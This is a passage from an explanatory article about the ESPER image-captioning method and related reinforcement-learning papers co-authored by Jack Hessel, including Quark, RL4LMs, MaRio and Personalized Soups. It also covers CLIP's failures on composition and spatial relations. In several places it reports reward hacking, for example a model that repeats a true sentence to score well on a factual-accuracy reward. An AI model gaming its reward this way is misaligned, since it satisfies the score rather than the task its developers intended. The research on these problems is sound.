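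Other work uses similarity as only one part of the reward. In *Perception Before Reasoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model in two stages to describe an image before answering a question about it. The first-stage reward combined a CLIP-type similarity with the share of important keywords in the description, its format and its length. The similarity term stops increasing above a threshold, so the model has no incentive to raise similarity further once the description fits well enough. In the second stage, they dropped the similarity term and rewarded correct answers and format.

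*Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the caption as a search query instead of scoring it against the image. Jia and colleagues argue that rewards from image-text models invite reward hacking because those models are poor at judging how objects and attributes combine. Their system retrieves the five images whose own captions best match the new caption, then rewards that caption if the images resemble one another and the original. If the caption is vague, the retrieved images differ from one another, and if it is wrong, they differ from the original. Jia and colleagues say the method needs no additional annotation, but the images it searches already have detailed captions, so the claim needs the same kind of qualification as ESPER's "without paired data".

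Jia and colleagues also point to recent work that gives the caption to another model and bases the reward on how well that model then performs a task. Answering questions about the image is a natural task, since the model can't say how many chairs there are if the caption leaves the number out. A third option is for a language model to judge the caption directly. Jain and colleagues tested a reward that added a judge's score to CLIP similarity and CIDEr, and precision rose only to 79.7%. They cite evidence that such judges accept about 96% of valid outputs but catch fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A judge of that kind could easily accept a plausible invention like ESPER's rain.

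A more basic problem with modern captions is that CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, which was plenty for ESPER's short texts. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues altered captions averaging 150 words, for example by changing a colour or a number. In 43% of the pairs of original and altered captions, the change came after CLIP's cut-off, so the score stayed the same. Across all pairs, the median cosine fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. Under ESPER's formula, that difference amounts to 0.45, less than half the normal variation between sampled texts.

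Their alternative trains a very small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to prefer original captions to altered ones. This version did well on benchmarks for reward models but didn't help pick the most truthful of 16 captions. When they retrained the layer on the captioner's own mistakes, choosing captions with it reduced the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 percentage points, even though its benchmark scores fell.

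## How does ESPER fit Hessel's other work on reinforcement learning?

In 2022 and 2023, Hessel co-authored ESPER and four other papers on training language models with automatic rewards. The five papers use many of the same methods, but only ESPER involves images.

Hessel, according to his CV and homepage, finished a PhD in computer science at Cornell University in 2020, spent three years at the Allen Institute for AI and joined the founding team of Samaya AI in October 2023. In August 2025 he announced on Bluesky that he would join Anthropic the following month, and his homepage now lists him as a researcher there.

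Calling these papers a research programme is an interpretation, since Hessel doesn't seem to present them that way. The representative works on his homepage are a benchmark for understanding humour in New Yorker cartoons, a test of whether multimodal models really combine images and text, and MERLOT, a model that learns from video. His talks from 2022 and 2023 have titles such as "The Case for Reasoning Beyond Recognition", and none of the titles mentions reinforcement learning or alignment. In December 2024, Hessel did write that reinforcement learning with process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, was "quite promising for problems with easily verified solutions", such as some mathematics and coding problems. Verifying that a text fits a photograph is much harder, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of ESPER.

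Judging by their author lists, the five papers seem to be a group effort. Hessel is joint second author of one and further down the list on the others. Yejin Choi, who hosted him as a postdoctoral researcher, co-authored all five, and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu co-authored four.

### Quark: sorting text by reward

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) is a method for training GPT-2 to unlearn habits such as toxic language. Hessel was joint second author of the paper, which appeared in the same month as the ESPER preprint. GPT-2 continues a large set of prompts, and an automatic scorer rates each continuation. Quark sorts the results by score into equal groups, five in the toxicity experiment, and puts a special token in front of each text to mark its group. GPT-2 then trains on all the groups by next-token prediction, with a KL penalty, and so learns what kind of text follows each token.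 In the next round, it writes with the top group's token in front, and the new texts are added to the pool, which is sorted again. After training, the top group's token is still included in every input.

Quark avoids PPO's value model and its limit on the size of updates. Lu and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, a Google service. They drew 25 continuations of each test prompt. At least one was toxic for 52% of prompts with plain GPT-2, 4.4% after PPO and 3.5% after Quark.

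However, Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test result, so the human ratings are a useful check. On the main set of prompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. This doesn't quite support Lu and colleagues' statement that people found Quark's text less toxic than that of every other method. Quark did do better than PPO on story prompts, by 15% to 8%, and on fluency.

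Training only on the top group worked badly. Toxicity fell further, to 1.4%, but the measure of variety in word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Also training on the worse texts apparently keeps the model from settling on a few safe phrases.

ESPER's KL penalty covers only the token that GPT-2 chose, while Quark's covers the whole vocabulary. Lu and colleagues also tried the single-token version in Quark, and both toxicity and fluency were slightly worse than with no penalty at all. The differences were small, and Quark is a different algorithm from the PPO that ESPER uses, so this is only weak evidence that ESPER's penalty was badly designed.

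### RL4LMs: when does reinforcement learning help?

Evidence from PPO itself favours keeping the KL penalty. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022), on which Hessel is the fourth of eight authors, introduced RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. One of its tasks was to continue a partial film review as positively as possible. PPO raised the sentiment classifier's average score from 0.49 to 0.60. Without the penalty the score reached 0.84, but the text read less naturally, and its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 33.8 to 41.9.

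The penalty can also do harm. On two tasks where the original model performed poorly, staying close to it pushed the trained model towards nonsense, such as copying parts of the input. Ramamurthy and colleagues fixed this by first training on human examples, then measuring drift from the resulting model.

The film review task belongs to GRUE, a benchmark of seven writing tasks that also includes summarising, translation and dialogue. Each task is scored on both success at the task and how natural the language is, which makes it harder to do well by exploiting a single metric. The paper also introduces NLPO, a variant of PPO that restricts which tokens the model may choose. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens at every step, and Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that this made training unstable. NLPO keeps a slightly outdated copy of the policy and allows only the smallest set of the copy's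 most likely tokens that covers 90% of the probability. It refreshes the copy at intervals, so the restriction adapts to the task. NLPO scored only slightly higher than PPO on film reviews (0.61 against 0.60), but it did better on all seven tasks when both followed supervised training.

The results are less clear than the abstract's conclusion that reinforcement learning is generally better than supervised training at aligning models with human preferences. By automatic measures, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on only two of the seven tasks. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six. When people judged five of the tasks, the combination won on three. Similarly, ESPER did far better on COCO when GPT-2 had first learned from caption text.

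Most of these rewards were standard metrics, but one experiment used human preferences. People compared 417 pairs of sentences, and a model learned to predict their choices. That model then supplied the reward for further training. People preferred the resulting sentences in 682 cases and those from a model trained on METEOR in 587 (about 54% to 46%), a real but modest improvement.

### Combining several rewards

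Lu and colleagues ended their paper with three suggestions for future work: handling several rewards at once, using rewards related to human preferences, and training fewer parameters. Two of Hessel's 2023 papers follow up on the first two suggestions, which is probably the best evidence for a continuing line of work. ESPER matches the third because it trains only a small encoder, but it appeared too early to be a response to it.

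Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, extended Quark to several rewards. Their method, MaRio, trains a model with 0.7 billion parameters to write a short explanation and then answer a question. The model first learns from explanations written by GPT-3, a much larger model. MaRio then scores its explanations in four ways:

- Plausibility is the score that a separate commonsense model gives the explanation.
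- Consistency is how much the explanation raises a helper model's probability of the right answer.
- Diversity is the share of word sequences that don't repeat.
- Correctness is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

MaRio gives each text a separate token for each reward, so the model can learn, for example, that an explanation is plausible but repetitive. ESPER adds the terms of its reward into one number, which loses that information. MaRio's experiments include a simpler method that also combines the rewards into one number, by training Quark on their product. On each of five question sets, whichever version of MaRio did better on that set was more accurate than the product method, by 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 57.6% after supervised training, 62.0% with the product and 65.1% with MaRio. People preferred MaRio's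 explanations to the supervised model's in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the question set.

Ramnath and colleagues also describe a failure much like ESPER's repetitive continuations. They rewarded factual accuracy, using a larger language model to judge whether each explanation was true. The small model began to repeat itself, since a true sentence is still true when repeated. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. Adding the diversity reward stopped the repetition, but then the model wrote incomplete explanations. This suggests that giving ESPER's repetition penalty more weight might have replaced the repetition with another problem.

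In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) dealt with rewards that conflict because people want different things. They defined three pairs of opposite preferences: an answer for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, a concise answer or a thorough one, and a friendly answer or an unfriendly one. Choosing one from each pair gives eight combinations. They had GPT-4 judge which of two answers better met a given preference, and trained a reward model on its choices. They then used PPO to train a separate version of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of the six preferences.

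To serve someone who wants, say, simple, concise and friendly answers, the method takes a weighted average of the parameters of the three matching models:

merged model = w₁ × model₁ + w₂ × model₂ + w₃ × model₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

No further training is needed. With ten such pairs, there would be 1,024 combinations but only 20 models to train.

The main comparison was with a single model trained on all eight combinations. The merged models won 53% of direct comparisons when GPT-4 judged, but only 44% when humans did. Jang and colleagues report this discrepancy and describe the merged models as competitive. GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so the merged models may have learned some of its particular preferences. That is a guess, because the single model learned from the same labels and did better with human judges.

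### How much do the papers have in common?

| Method | Where the reward comes from | What is trained | What keeps the text fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | CLIP similarity between image and text | Small encoder, with GPT-2 frozen | KL penalty, text-only likelihood, repetition penalty |
| Quark | Toxicity or sentiment scorer, or a count of repeated phrases | GPT-2 | KL penalty, training on all reward groups |
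| NLPO | Task metrics, sentiment classifier or model of human choices | GPT-2 or T5, another language model | KL penalty, limits on which tokens are allowed |
| MaRio | Plausibility and consistency models, repetition count, correct answers | T5 | KL penalty, diversity reward |
| Personalized Soups | Model of GPT-4's choices | Small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter model for each preference | No specific safeguard in the main text |

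ESPER and Hessel's other work on reinforcement learning both let the model write, score the finished text automatically and stop the model from drifting too far. But much of this approach was already standard in preference alignment by 2022, so the similarity alone doesn't show that ESPER grew out of his other work.

These projects differ more in their goals than in their methods. Personalized Soups and the RL4LMs experiment with human choices are preference alignment in the full sense. Quark comes close because it removes behaviour most people don't want, although its scorers don't represent any particular person's wishes. MaRio rewards qualities that make an explanation useful. ESPER's reward measures only whether a text fits a picture, so CLIP similarity wouldn't penalize a cruel joke about someone in a photograph if the joke fit the image.

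ESPER fits at least as well into Hessel's longer-running work on connecting images, sound and text, where reinforcement learning looks like a new method. His PhD thesis was called *Learning from Multimodal Web Data*, and in 2019 he published on finding links between images and sentences in the same document without supervision. Another paper from 2022, written with Youngjae Yu and others, connected audio to text without parallel data.

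### What CLIP can't reward

In 2023 Hessel returned to CLIP with Amita Kamath, a former intern of his, and Kai-Wei Chang. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), they studied how much of a caption's information is kept when CLIP turns it into a single vector. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from these vectors, then tested it on 18,100 short descriptions.

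With ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Yu and colleagues used for ESPER, the reconstruction was exactly right for 38% of descriptions like "an orange cat", 7% of those like "a cat chasing a dog" and 0.3% of those like "two cats". Exact matching is a strict test, and only 3% of descriptions as simple as "a cat" passed it, because the reconstructions tended to add details. But with a text encoder built for this purpose, 93% of the descriptions were reconstructed intact, excluding those with numbers or negations, so a single vector can hold the information.

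The second part of the study is more directly relevant to using CLIP as a reward. Kamath and colleagues collected pairs of COCO images with captions that differed by one word. A model got a pair right if it scored the correct caption higher for both images, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. A larger version of CLIP got 85% of pairs right when the captions differed in an adjective, such as a blue or a white fire hydrant, but only 8% when they differed in whether one object was to the left or the right of another. A score that far below chance suggests that CLIP usually scored the same caption higher for both images.

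A companion study, *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), focused on spatial relations. The researchers photographed household objects in different arrangements, including unusual ones such as a dog on a table, and asked 18 models to choose the right preposition. Given four options, ESPER's version of CLIP chose correctly 31% of the time. On COCO photographs with two options, it was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people scored 97%. As a control, the researchers edited objects to be red, yellow, green or blue, and the four CLIP-based models they tested always chose the right colour.

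These results imply a limit on what ESPER could learn. Suppose GPT-2 writes that a dog is to the left of a bicycle in one sample and to the right in another. If CLIP can't tell which is correct better than chance, it will give the wrong text the higher reward about half the time. Over many photographs, the updates cancel out or favour whichever wording CLIP tends to score higher regardless of the picture. Longer training or a stronger encoder would only make ESPER better at raising the same flawed score. ESPER's other reward terms can't correct the error because none of them checks the text against the image.

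The problem may also start with ESPER's input. Its encoder receives only CLIP's image vector, so ESPER can't describe an arrangement that the vector doesn't capture. Kamath and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image vectors support analogies, such as whether the difference between a mug on a table and a mug under it matches the difference for a bowl. The analogies held 9% of the time for positions and 61% for colours. The test detects only simple, regular patterns, so the vectors could contain spatial information in some other form.

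ESPER's tendency to miscount people fits these findings, because CLIP's text vectors preserve numbers poorly. But ESPER's experiments don't isolate the cause, and GPT-2 could have introduced some of the mistakes. A CLIP reward should work much better for colours and simple actions, where CLIP is fairly reliable.

Replacing CLIP with another model from that time would have helped only a little. The best of the 18 models averaged 60% across the spatial tests, compared with 42% for guessing, and Kamath and colleagues found that extra training on spatial examples didn't dramatically improve results. One likely reason is that people rarely write down spatial relations. In LAION-2B, a large collection of web images and captions similar to CLIP's training data, only 0.2% of captions contained a clearly spatial preposition. In November 2026, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* examined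 the problem in more recent models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.
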